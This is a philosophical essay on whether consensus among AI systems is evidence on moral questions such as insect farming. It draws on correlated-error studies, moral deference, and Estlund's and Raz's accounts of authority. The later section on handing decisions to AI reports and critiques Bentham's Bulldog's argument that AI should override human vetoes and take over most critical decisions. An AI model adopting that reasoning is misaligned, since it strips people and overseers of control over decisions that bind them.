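Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that scientists never reached a consensus on eugenics, though it can look like a consensus that went terribly wrong. Many biologists supported eugenics by the 1920s, and more than 30 American states eventually passed laws under which doctors sterilised some 60,000 people judged unfit. But social scientists such as the anthropologist Franz Boas objected that its supporters mistook the effects of people's surroundings for heredity. Socialist geneticists, including Hermann Muller and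 J. B. S. Haldane, objected to its class prejudice.

Miller's conditions also count against treating the agreement on eugenics as evidence. People used words like "unfit" and "feeble-minded" so loosely that two supporters might not have agreed about who should have children. As for the evidence, Miller mentions that the intelligence tests the US government gave new immigrants in the 1920s required knowledge of American culture. The supporters were mostly comfortable and well educated, while the people whom doctors sterilised were mostly poor and had no say.

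This is some comfort, though it would have been harder to see at the time. Boas published his criticism in 1916, and Muller did not attack the American movement publicly until 1932. A layperson who had asked leading geneticists in 1912 would have heard much support and little dissent. Whether Boas's objection breaks the consensus also depends on whether anthropologists count as qualified, and knowing that he was right inclines us to say they do.

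Applying the lesson to moral conclusions raises a further difficulty. In 1939 Muller and Haldane signed a manifesto saying that nobody could compare people's genetic worth while their living conditions were so unequal, but still favouring conscious selection to guide human heredity once conditions had improved. So the dispute among geneticists was largely about facts and fairness, and many of the critics accepted the basic aim. Some of the firmest moral opposition to sterilisation came from the Catholic Church, so a layperson who surveyed only geneticists might have noticed the dispute about heredity and missed the moral objection.

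If that is right, a moral consensus needs to include more kinds of people than a scientific one. It is less clear what kinds of members a consensus among AI systems would need. The systems could all be excellent at moral philosophy and still miss an objection that would be obvious to a priest or a mealworm farmer.

### How many opinions a thousand systems have

The AI systems in the insect example could probably meet Miller's condition about shared meanings, because they learned from much of the same writing and so use words in similar ways. A developer could check whether they mean the same thing by "small harms add up" by asking each to judge the same twenty cases. If they agreed on the sentence but disagreed about the cases, they would not really have a consensus.

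The condition about evidence is harder to meet because there is evidence on both sides. Many people would save one person from torture rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, which suggests that small harms don't always add up to a large one. A group of systems that gave reasons to discount this judgment would come closer to meeting the condition than one that never mentioned it. A layperson can check whether the report includes such reasons, even though she can't assess them.

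Diversity is where AI systems look weakest, and here it is possible to put numbers on the problem. If *n* judges have errors that correlate with one another to degree *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. When *r* is 0, all *n* of them count, and when *r* is 1, they count as one. A thousand copies with *r* = 0.5 count as about two independent judges, and with *r* = 0.1 as about ten. The number can never exceed 1/*r*, so a million copies with *r* = 0.5 still count as two. With *r* = 0.1, the first ten systems are already worth about five independent ones, and the other 990 add only five more.

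The formula applies strictly to averages of numerical estimates, such as estimates of the probability that larvae suffer, and only roughly to yes-or-no verdicts. It also doesn't account for how accurate each opinion is. If 25 independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time about a yes-or-no question, their majority is right about 85 per cent of the time, but that falls to about 15 per cent if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time. Making AI systems more independent would therefore help only if they are already better than chance, and we don't know that they are on a question as unfamiliar as tiny harms to trillions of larvae.

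### Mistakes that language models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Looking only at mistakes matters because two accurate models will agree most of the time simply by being right. The data were answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and one run by HuggingFace (349 models).

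| | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models agreed somewhat more when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate. On Helm, sharing a company added about two percentage points to a pair's agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about five. On HuggingFace, sharing a company added about seven points and the same increase in accuracy added about one. The more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them on different architectures. When one Google model and one from a company called Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

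Some of this is less worrying than it sounds, because exam writers include wrong answers that look right, and people fall for the same ones too. Kim and colleagues compared the models with random choice, which makes any tempting wrong answer look like a flaw the models share. However, they cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

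The part of the study most relevant to laypeople is probably a smaller one about judging job applicants. Twenty models from five companies rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with their own for 450 pairs of résumés and jobs. The errors of models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula, the twenty models are therefore worth about one and a half independent judges.

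The correlation is probably overstated, which would make the twenty models worth somewhat more than that. The researchers counted any difference from their own ratings as an error, so if they were too harsh on a candidate, all twenty models appeared to make the same mistake. This problem would be far worse in ethics, where people disagree about the right answers. We can measure how similar the systems' answers to a disputed moral question are, but to measure how similar their errors are, we would first have to decide which answer is right.

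A little evidence suggests that commercial AI systems can agree on moral questions where the answer is not obvious. In 2023, Nino Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 language models 1,367 moral scenarios. When the right choice was fairly obvious, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most models made it. In the ambiguous scenarios, many models did not clearly favor one choice, but some did, and the closed models sold by commercial developers tended to agree with one another. The models tested are now very old.

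Goel and colleagues (2025), whose work Kim and colleagues summarise, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure that accounts for how confident a model is in each answer. Both studies predate today's systems. If the trend has continued, the systems best able to reflect on ethics would also be the ones whose agreement adds the least evidence beyond a single system's answer.

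Shared mistakes are also a problem when AI systems check one another's work. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' exam answers without the answer key. The judges gave most of the weaker models higher scores than they deserved, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. A panel of AI reviewers that approved the reasoning about insects might likewise be approving mistakes its members would have made themselves.

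### Where the agreement comes from

Bentham's Bulldog suggests checking whether different AI models converge, because models that were finding the truth should reach the same conclusions. He would trust them only on subjects where they agree. But models with a shared bias should also agree, so the layperson needs to know how likely the models would be to agree if the conclusion were false.

Suppose that, given how their developers trained them, the systems had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing that insect farming is wrong if it is wrong, and an 80 per cent chance of agreeing that it is wrong if it isn't. Their agreement should then raise someone's confidence that insect farming is wrong from 50 per cent to about 54 per cent. If different training had made these chances 60 and 5 per cent, agreement would have been less likely either way, but it should raise that person's confidence from 50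 per cent to about 92 per cent. These invented figures illustrate why a surprising consensus is stronger evidence than an expected one.

Shared training can make agreement among AI systems predictable in at least two ways. First, systems from different companies learn from overlapping collections of text, so a view that is common in those collections will be common among the systems. Second, developers set out the values they train for in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Several of these documents might include an instruction to take animals' interests seriously, but their writers may have read the same philosophers and worked at the same companies, so they may not have reached that view independently.

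One way to separate these causes from real inquiry is to ask the systems for their verdicts before they deliberate. If nearly all of them already think that insect farming is wrong, the weeks of deliberation did not produce the agreement. If they start out divided and end up agreeing, inquiry is a better explanation, but the systems may also have given in to one another. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, a note saying that experts or most respondents favoured an answer often changed a model's answer. Coady draws on economists' research into information cascades, in which people who can see earlier choices stop relying on their own evidence. If the first three or four systems to report happened to agree, the others might follow, and a thousand verdicts would then depend on those few judgments.

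Long reflection within the group does not solve this problem. Lackey observes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that the more insular a community is, the more easily its beliefs survive its members' careful reflection. Nguyen's runaway echo chambers have much the same problem. AI systems that deliberate only with similar systems could easily be in this position, though nothing forces a developer to isolate them.

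Developers could test their own influence more directly by training several versions of a system on documents that say different things about animals, including one that doesn't mention them, and then letting each version deliberate separately. If the verdicts varied with the documents, the layperson could ignore them. If even the versions trained to favour farmers' interests came to oppose insect farming, the documents would not explain the agreement. The rest of the training data still might, and it is much more expensive to vary.

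### Comparing the systems with philosophers

Moral philosophers have also read many of the same books, and they have not converged. The 2020 PhilPapers survey collected the views of roughly 1,800 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries. About 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards deontology, which gives a central place to duties and rights, 31 per cent towards consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and 37 per cent towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Some chose more than one. Respondents also favoured moral realism over anti-realism, by 62 per cent to 26.

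Forty-eight per cent thought that eating meat and other animal products was permissible in ordinary circumstances, 26 per cent rejected only meat, and 18 per cent rejected both. About 65 per cent thought that some fish are conscious, and about 35 per cent thought the same of flies. They agreed more on some other practical questions, such as capital punishment, which about 75 per cent opposed.

If AI systems agreed almost unanimously about insects, they would have reached a consensus that philosophers have not reached even about cattle. They might have done so by working through arguments too long for any human to finish in a career. But systems that learned from the writings of all these camps had no obvious reason to start out in agreement. If they did, a likely explanation is that the later stages of training, in which developers shape a system's behaviour, removed the variety of views.

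A majority among philosophers is not straightforward evidence either, because it may owe a lot to a few influential teachers and departments. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* points out that both sides of the debate about such majorities had failed to estimate how much this dependence weakens them as evidence. It uses jury theorems, mathematical results about when majorities outperform individuals, to improve on this. So the 62 per cent for moral realism may also represent far fewer independent opinions than it seems to.

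Lackey discusses a view that extends McGrath's argument about disputed moral questions. On this view, if neither side has more reason to suspect the other of error than itself, neither knows that it is right, and so nobody is an expert. One reply uses Goldman's distinction between primary questions, such as whether abortion is wrong, and secondary questions, such as which arguments bear on it. People divided on the primary question can still be experts on the secondary ones. Similarly, AI systems might deserve a good deal of trust when they agree about which considerations matter for insect farming, but much less when they agree about whether it is wrong.

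The survey also suggests a use for philosophers' disagreement. Researchers could give the systems' best arguments to philosophers from each camp, let them discuss the arguments with critics, and ask for their views again six months later. If both consequentialists and deontologists moved towards the systems' conclusion, the agreement would have spread to people with different training who had defended other views in print. If only the consequentialists moved, the systems might just be refining one camp's theory.

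### Making AI agreement worth more

Developers who want agreement among their AI systems to count as evidence have to plan for that before asking the question. *Value of independence between experts* describes "critical triangulation", in which groups that draw on a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a mistaken hypothesis. More autonomous experts make better use of the group's different viewpoints. This suggests that the number of systems matters less than how many different objections they can and will raise.

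For the question about insects, a reasonable design might go as follows:

1. Use systems from several developers, with training data and value documents that differ as much as possible.
2. Have each system record its verdict and reasons before it sees any other system's.
3. Assign some systems to build the best case that small harms do not add up, whatever they first concluded.
4. Let the systems criticise one another, and publish who changed their verdict and which argument changed it.
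5. Bring in human critics from outside the field, including people who would lose by the conclusion.
6. Run the same group on questions whose answers are known, and publish how often its members make the same mistakes.

The third step is Kitcher's remedy, except that systems argue for a view because they are instructed to, rather than out of ambition. One weakness is that a system that is only following instructions may argue less well than one that reached the view by itself. Nobody is likely to think of every objection to a view they don't hold. It would be better to include some systems that actually concluded that small harms never add up, if any exist.

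The last step would give the layperson a rough value for *r* based on checkable questions, so she would have to assume that the systems' moral errors are about as closely related as their other errors. They might be more closely related, because value documents affect moral answers more than answers about chemistry. The organisers could also test the group with a planted error, such as a subtly bad argument about a question they have already settled. If the systems all accepted it, their agreement about insects would be very weak evidence.

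The most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, so the easiest way to get a more varied group is to add weaker models, which may disagree because they reason badly. Giving some systems strange values would also produce disagreement, but the dissent of a system trained to despise insects is no better evidence than the agreement of one trained to love them. Useful variety comes from different starting points that a reasonable person might hold, and choosing those takes some moral judgment.

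A developer can run another thousand copies of a system cheaply, but training even one new system on different data takes a great deal of money and computing power. Ten systems from separate training efforts, with a correlation of *r* = 0.1 between them, would be worth about five independent opinions, which is more than any number of copies with *r* = 0.5 could provide. Agreement among a million AI systems would sound more impressive than agreement among ten, so laypeople should ask how many separate training efforts produced them.

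## Deciding whether a reliable source may settle a moral question

Suppose the agreement about insects does come from many separate training efforts, and the systems have passed every other test. Their developers had nothing to gain from the answer, the systems changed their verdicts only for good arguments, and people who took their moral advice years ago still endorse it. The layperson then has good reason to think the systems are usually right about moral questions. How she may use their answer depends on whether she is deciding for herself or for other people. She can stop buying fish raised on mealworms without asking anyone, but a ban would bind farmers who have never trusted the systems.

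### Whether its word can settle what she believes

The philosopher Alison Hills objects to moral deference because she thinks morality calls for understanding as well as correct beliefs. In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair illustrate this kind of objection with Karen, who believes that euthanasia is sometimes permissible, but only because her partner thinks so. Even if her partner is right, Karen can't say why euthanasia is permissible in some cases and not in others. An ideally good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, so Karen falls short of that ideal even when she acts correctly.

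People who quit smoking deserve no less credit if they don't know how smoke damages cells. The objection that people who defer on moral questions lack understanding therefore assumes that moral beliefs serve a different purpose from scientific ones. Even if they do, the objection shows only that people who defer are missing something worth having. If larvae can suffer, they benefit just as much when people stop farming them without understanding why they should.

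David Enoch defends moral deference by considering the people who would suffer from a mistake. Suppose a woman judges hard moral questions correctly 60 per cent of the time and knows a friend does so 80 per cent of the time. If she always acts on her own judgment, she will act wrongly in 40 cases out of 100 instead of 20. Enoch thinks it would be wrong for her to impose that extra risk on others to decide for herself. A doctor who ignored a more reliable colleague would wrong her patients in the same way. Here the argument relies on morality being like medicine, but it is much easier to find out who is more reliable in medicine than in morality.

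Paulina Sliwa also plays down the contrast with science. People often ask for moral advice when they suspect they are biased or out of their depth, and nobody finds this strange. On her view, deference looks bad when the question is so easy that needing help with it reveals poor judgment, but the insect question isn't easy.

Lee and colleagues explore an intermediate position, that testimony can give someone a reason to revise a moral judgment but not to form one. They compare this to a diner who quickly works out that her share of the bill is £17.88, then learns that the other nine, who are just as good at arithmetic, all got £17.99. Their agreement is a sign that she made a mistake. Similarly, a layperson who thought insect farming was harmless could become less sure, or suspend judgment, when the AI systems gave a different answer. But someone who had never thought about insects could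 not form a view from the systems' testimony.

This position would make the layperson stop at an odd place. Suppose she starts out 20 per cent confident that insect farming is wrong, and the systems are nine times as likely to call it wrong if it is wrong as if it isn't. If they call it wrong, then by Bayes' theorem she should become about 69 per cent confident. She would accept that result for a scientific claim, but for a moral claim she has to stop at suspending judgment. The problem hardly arises for Lee and colleagues, who discuss advisers no better than oneself. Suspending judgment may still be enough to change what she does, since she might stop buying the fish if she were unsure whether trillions of larvae were being wronged.

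Lee and colleagues also suggest a restriction that seems to apply only to moral questions. In one example, Sally and Bertie are equally reliable moral judges, and both say that eating meat is wrong. Sally never eats it, while Bertie eats mostly steak and invests in factory farms. Lee and colleagues think Sally's testimony should count for more, though they report that a referee disagreed. An oncologist who smokes, however, is no worse a source about lung cancer. One explanation they offer is that moral inquiry aims to get people to act rightly together, and Bertie's testimony does not serve that aim. If they are right, the layperson should find out how the AI systems behave. A system would resemble Bertie if it condemned insect farming in one conversation and helped a mealworm farm double its output in the next.

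Dular (2017), in *Moral Testimony under Oppression*, argues that people have a duty not to defer when they are unsure and believe that someone else is more reliable, which is when deference seems most sensible. She reasons that self-doubt and a reputation for reliability both depend on social status, so deference would sustain unjust hierarchies. AI systems have no social class, but the people with the least confidence in their own judgment might be the first to defer to them.

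### Why relying on scientists fits self-government

Hardly any voter can follow the research behind drinking water rules, but few people call the rules undemocratic for that reason. Anderson argues that such policies remain democratically legitimate as long as citizens can judge which scientists to trust. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should choose society's aims, while politicians and experts work out how to achieve them. By aims he means "all the non-instrumental values and the trade-offs between those values", as Ivanković (2015) reports in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting* (2017) gives the example of trade policy. Voters don't know enough economics to choose between free trade and protection, but they can decide how to weigh wealth against, say, secure jobs.

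Citizens also need a way to know whether experts are pursuing the aims citizens chose. Christiano relies partly on chains of people who understand one another. An economist explains a policy to an analyst, who explains it to politicians and journalists, who explain it to voters. Each step loses some detail, but people still have a fair chance of discovering a serious fault in the science. If AI systems reached a conclusion through reasoning that nobody could follow, the first link in this chain would be missing.

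Christiano leaves the choice of society's aims to citizens, but not because they are experts on values. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), he says that modern societies have no "publicly acceptable moral expertise". One person may recognise that another knows better, but people have no shared standard for deciding who does. They also tend to judge these questions in ways that favour their own interests. A state that officially gave some people more power would therefore be telling the rest that their interests mattered less.

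AI systems could fit into this arrangement as experts on the factual parts of the insect question and on what people's own values imply. Ivanković mentions Emma Bullock's example of a Muslim patient who wrongly thinks that an intravenous drip would break his fast. Correcting him would serve his own aims. But the claims that equal suffering counts equally and that small harms add up are about aims and trade-offs.

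Even so, citizens could vote for a ban because they trusted the systems. Christiano says citizens have to choose whom to listen to, but he doesn't say they must listen only to humans. Such a ban would be compatible with self-government, because every farmer would have had the same vote as everyone else. It would not be if the systems' verdict became law without a vote.

### Value judgments that experts already make

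One might object that experts already settle questions of value. Suppose economists are assessing a dam that will cause a million dollars of damage in a hundred years. To compare this with costs today, they apply a discount rate, which reduces the weight of a loss for each year of delay. The damage counts as about $370,000 today at a rate of 1 per cent a year, and about $7,600 at 5 per cent. The choice of rate depends partly on what people owe to those who are not yet born, yet most voters have never heard of the discount rate. A defender of AI decision-making could say that letting AI systems decide about insects would only extend this practice.

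The practice is open to criticism. If scientists have no special expertise about values, as Anderson says, economists' training does not entitle them to choose how much future people count. But economists work within aims others set. A legislature decides whether it wants dams at all, and it can order a different discount rate once someone points out how much depends on it. In the insect case, by contrast, the systems would mostly be making a value judgment.

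The objection still means that opponents of AI decision-making cannot simply say that only citizens may ever decide questions of value. They have to argue that some value judgments are too large, too well hidden or too hard to reverse to hand over. These are matters of degree. A hospital might let an AI system decide how much weight to give waiting time when scheduling operations, as long as the hospital published the weight and doctors could change it.

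### What makes the source boss

The usual argument for rule by the knowledgeable, which philosophers call epistocracy, has three parts. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians lists them as David Estlund, a political philosopher, states them:

1. At least some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some citizens know more of these answers, or are better at finding them.
3. Their greater knowledge justifies giving them political authority over the others.

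Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better therefore has a right to rule. Patients let doctors make decisions because they have agreed to treatment, but most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs another basis.

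Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, distinguishes legitimacy from authority. A state is legitimate if the process behind its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. It has authority if its commands can create duties. Estlund thinks the justification for such power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, meaning roughly all reasonable ones. So even if one religion is true, the state can't rule in its name, because reasonable people reject it. Estlund makes a similar point about economists in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), published by Cato Unbound as part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. He argues that reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates should have more power, and that this is enough to defeat a proposal to give them more, whether or not he shares the doubt.

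The layperson may therefore be right to believe the AI systems' conclusion about insects without the systems having a right to impose it. A mealworm farmer could look at all the systems' test results and still doubt that they show good moral judgment. If Nguyen is right that no credential for moral expertise can win everyone's acceptance while people disagree about morality, some reasonable people will always have such doubts.

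Whether the systems pass depends on which points of view are qualified. Counting only people who accept the tests as qualified would make passing trivial, while no government could satisfy everyone. David Copp objects that a key feature of the requirement is a stipulation. Estlund answers in his *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011) that one can defend a theory by comparing the whole approach with its rivals, without proving every step. Mulligan argues that the requirement would also rule out democracy, since people can reasonably object to any political arrangement. Estlund thinks democracy passes because nobody has to accept that someone else judges better when everyone gets one vote.

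Caplan's simpler complaint, in *The Bossy Majority* (2006), is that a majority that imposes a tariff also bosses consumers around, and does so without knowing better. Estlund replies in *On Bosses* (2006) that he has nothing against bosses as such, and that his question sometimes has a satisfactory answer. Caplan's complaint is stronger for insects than for tariffs, because consumers can vote against a tariff but larvae have no say in a law that allows people to farm them. Leaving the law as it is would also impose a decision on some who never agreed to it.

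The philosopher Jason Brennan avoids the fallacy by appealing to voters' ignorance rather than experts' knowledge. According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he holds that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, which does not require claiming that knowing more entitles anyone to rule. Someone could similarly argue that people who can't judge the moral standing of larvae should not decide their fate. But nearly everyone fails that test, including most experts, and disqualifying them would not by itself give an AI the right to decide.

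Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund has not ruled out every form of epistocracy, but it offers another reason why better judgment may not justify more power. The available options can depend on who is choosing. Suppose that voters, after a long argument, choose a partial ban on insect farming, and farmers mostly obey it. If AI systems had imposed a full ban instead, farmers might have evaded it, and the better law would then have had a worse result.

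### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority supports the opposite conclusion. He held that a person has legitimate authority over someone who would do better by following his directives than by trying to work out what to do herself. Doing better means acting more in line with the reasons that already apply to her. A hiker in fog, for example, already has a reason to avoid the cliff, and she will avoid it more reliably by doing as the guide says. Raz did not think the guide's authority also required her consent.

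If a larva's suffering gives a farmer a reason to close his farm, and he would act on such reasons more reliably by obeying the AI systems, then on this account they have authority over him, even if he dislikes them and never voted for them. The answer to Estlund's question would then be that the systems are boss because they help the farmer do what he already ought to do.

Raz limited his account in two ways. Authority varies from person to person, so a government may have none over a pharmacologist on the safety of drugs that she understands better than it does. It also fails where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well, as it probably does in choosing whom to marry. This second limit gives the farmer little reason to decide for himself, because although his independence may be valuable to him, his mistakes would harm the larvae.

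*Authority and Expertise* accepts that an expert's directives could justify this kind of authority but argues that they rarely justify political rule. A directive is useful only if people can identify and follow it more easily than the reasons behind it. In a society with many moral outlooks, citizens either have no good reason to make a policy of obeying experts or have reasons to obey different ones, so no expert has authority over everybody. AI systems could solve part of this problem, since "close the farm by March" is easier to follow than an argument about adding up tiny harms. They could solve the rest only if people with different outlooks had reason to trust the same systems. The objection therefore depends on how divided people are, and it would weaken if a public test of moral judgment ever convinced nearly everyone.

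Some defences of democracy do not depend on the quality of its decisions. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* describes a common view that people have a duty to obey democratic laws because everyone had an equal say in making them, even if another process would have produced better laws. On this view, a perfect record of moral judgment would not entitle AI systems to rule. On Raz's account, a good enough record would be decisive in many cases. The two sides disagree about whether political authority exists to get people to act well or to let them live together as equals.

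### The case for handing decisions to AI

Bentham's Bulldog firmly favors better decisions. His essay for Forethought argues that AI systems could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Developers can build AI with moral aims in mind, whereas humans did not evolve to be good. Future decisions may be very hard, such as how to divide up the resources of space without wasting most of them in competition. They may also come too fast for people to think them through.

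Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems to reflect on ethics and change their values for good reasons, because systems that preserved today's values would also preserve today's mistakes. He illustrates the stakes with two views in population ethics. Under totalism, the best world is the one with the most total welfare. Under critical-level theories, an extra life is good only if its welfare is above a certain level. The best world under totalism could therefore be bad under a critical-level theory if it were full of people below that level. He guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of a world run on the correct view, and that a world not steered by any moral view would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world.

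On this argument, advice from AI systems would not be enough. He compares a human veto over wiser AI systems to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, so he expects them to ignore AI advice that wild animals' suffering matters enormously. The moral errors that remain would tend to be the ones people least want to correct.

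He sets six conditions that AI systems should meet before people hand most critical decisions to them:

1. **Alignment.** People have strong evidence that the systems are not hiding other aims.
2. **Philosophical aptitude.** The systems care about finding moral truths and sometimes reach views that people don't hold. Philosophers could judge whether they surpass the best humans.
3. **No lock-in.** The systems remain willing to change their values.
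4. **Coherence.** Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which he says is not true of current models.
5. **Intelligence.** They are capable enough for the decisions in question, and vastly superior to humans before they take over most decisions.
6. **Testing.** They have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company, and people have spent some time making high-stakes decisions in consultation with them.

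These are sensible conditions for deciding whether AI systems are competent, but none requires the agreement of the people who would live under the systems' decisions. He brings in agreement when he describes how a handoff might happen. People might give political rights to digital minds, strike deals in which each side expects the AI to favour its view, or come to see how often humans make moral mistakes. A Forethought podcast with him also covers elected AI representatives, including a "President Claude". To stop one company from taking control, he suggests that governments could require systems from rival developers to agree on a plan before any power is handed over.

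### Whether a handoff would disenfranchise people

Bentham's Bulldog gives several replies to the worry that a handoff to AI would disenfranchise humans. One is that systems with better moral judgment would know if it was wrong for them to rule, and would then leave people to govern themselves. This reply relies on the systems to judge whether they should rule, and if they said yes, that answer would deserve the same suspicion as any other that profits the developers.

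He also says that people already accept being left out of decisions. They elect representatives, they don't let children vote, and nobody thinks the public must have a say in which cancer treatments researchers develop. But voters can dismiss representatives, and children get the vote when they grow up. Almost everyone shares the aim of curing cancer, so the cancer example is consistent with Christiano's division between aims and means.

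These examples rest on the view that democratic participation matters mainly because of its results, which Bentham's Bulldog finds plausible. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, gives evidence that the results depend heavily on who can vote. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that schools for Black Americans and poor whites in the South lost a great deal of funding after Black voters lost the vote in the late nineteenth century. Much of the money came back fairly soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Christiano also says that democracies have generally done much better than any self-described epistocracy.

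A defender of handoff can answer that the white politicians who cut those budgets lacked the wisdom and virtue that the AI systems are supposed to have. That is fair, but many rulers have thought themselves wise, and voters provided a check on those who were wrong. The same history also supports the worry that animals and digital minds, which have no vote, may fare badly, as disenfranchised humans did.

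His strongest reply concerns digital minds. He expects nearly all future beings with feelings to be digital, and thinks the only way to prevent a handoff would be to deny them political rights. If so, keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would. Someone who grounds democracy in equality should take this seriously. But the argument supports giving digital minds the vote because their interests count, not because they are wise. If they turned out to be as selfish and unreflective as human voters, as they might, giving them the vote would not produce the government of careful moral thinkers he wants.

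Equal votes are also harder to arrange for beings that can be copied. A company that ran a million copies of one system could gain a million votes, even though the copies together might hold little more than one independent opinion. Bentham's Bulldog wants governments to regulate the creation of new AI systems, which would help. Governments would still have to decide whether a copy is a new citizen, and humans would presumably make that decision first.

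His last reply is that even if disenfranchisement is bad, the stakes outweigh it. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans. He says not to take the number too literally, but concludes that a handoff could greatly benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost influence. If the alternative were terrible suffering for billions of existing beings, it would be hard to insist on keeping one's vote.

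The figure, though, depends on two disputed moral claims: that beings who do not yet exist count, and that benefits can be added up across enormous numbers of them. Someone who denies that small harms to trillions of larvae add up might also doubt parts of this sum. The systems' right to settle such questions would then rest partly on one side's answers to them. This circularity need not trouble someone who already accepts the claims, but it makes the argument a poor way to justify AI rule to those who don't.

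He also suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. This would leave people far more power over their own lives. Humans would also still decide what to do about insect farming on Earth, however reliable the AI systems were on that question. He admits that serious moral errors could continue in the solar system, but thinks the compromise is worth it.

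He adds that an early handoff should ideally be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. This would partly meet Estlund's objection, because people could take power back from a boss they no longer accepted. But the argument about Carlsen's chess moves applies to this power too. If people would reject the systems' most radical advice, they would probably use the convention when the systems started acting on it. Making the power too hard to use would prevent this, but it would also make the handoff hardly reversible.

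A legislature could try something much smaller, such as letting AI systems set the rules for insect farming for five years. The systems would have to publish their reasons, and the rules would lapse unless elected members voted to renew them. Farmers who objected could then vote against the members who supported renewal. Christiano could probably accept this more easily than Bentham's Bulldog, who hopes for the largest gains from decisions that voters would refuse to renew.

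## Checking how acceptance comes about

If voters renewed rules that AI systems had written for insect farming, this would show that people accepted the systems' judgment, but not why. The comparison with science justifies their acceptance only if that acceptance depends on signs that the systems deserve trust, such as a good record or having no stake in the answer. People who would have believed much worse systems just as readily may hold a true belief, and there may even be excellent reasons for it, but those reasons aren't why they believe it. Psychologists have studied how people respond to scientific consensus and to moral advice from AI, so we can partly check which kind of acceptance is common.

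### Hearing that scientists agree

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found that in most countries, most people trust scientists. Trust varied within and between countries, partly with political orientation, and Cologna and colleagues warn that even a small distrustful minority could affect how policymakers use evidence. The survey recorded attitudes at one time and tested no treatment, so it can't show whether people would trust scientists less if scientists became less trustworthy.

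Experiments get closer to this. Many examine the gateway belief model, which van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues first tested on 1,104 Americans in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). According to the model, when people hear that climate scientists agree, they raise their estimate of how many do. The higher estimate makes them more likely to believe that climate change is happening, is caused by humans and is worrying. These beliefs increase their support for public action.

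van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, repeated the test with 6,301 Americans, using quotas to match the population on age, education, politics and other characteristics. They hid their questions about global warming among others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch. Half the participants read that 97 per cent of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused global warming is happening, while the other half sorted words. Everyone answered the same questions before and after. The changes fitted the model, and the message also raised support for public action directly.

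The widest test so far is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Its 10,527 participants, recruited through social media, read either the 97 per cent message alone, a longer version adding that 88 per cent of experts call climate change a crisis, or a control message. The longer version changed beliefs no more than the short one. The table gives the short version's effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations.

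| What the researchers measured | Effect of the 97 per cent message (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 means that the average reader of the message gave a higher estimate than 68 per cent of the control group. For belief in human causation, the figure is 54 per cent, where 50 would mean no effect. The last two effects are small enough to be due to chance.

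### Whether beliefs follow the estimate

Psychologists disagree about how much consensus messages do besides correcting people's estimates of the consensus. Dan Kahan, who ran the experiment in which people judged climate authors by their conclusions, reanalysed the 2015 data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017). He reported that people who had read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message had changed key beliefs directly and support for action indirectly, through those beliefs.

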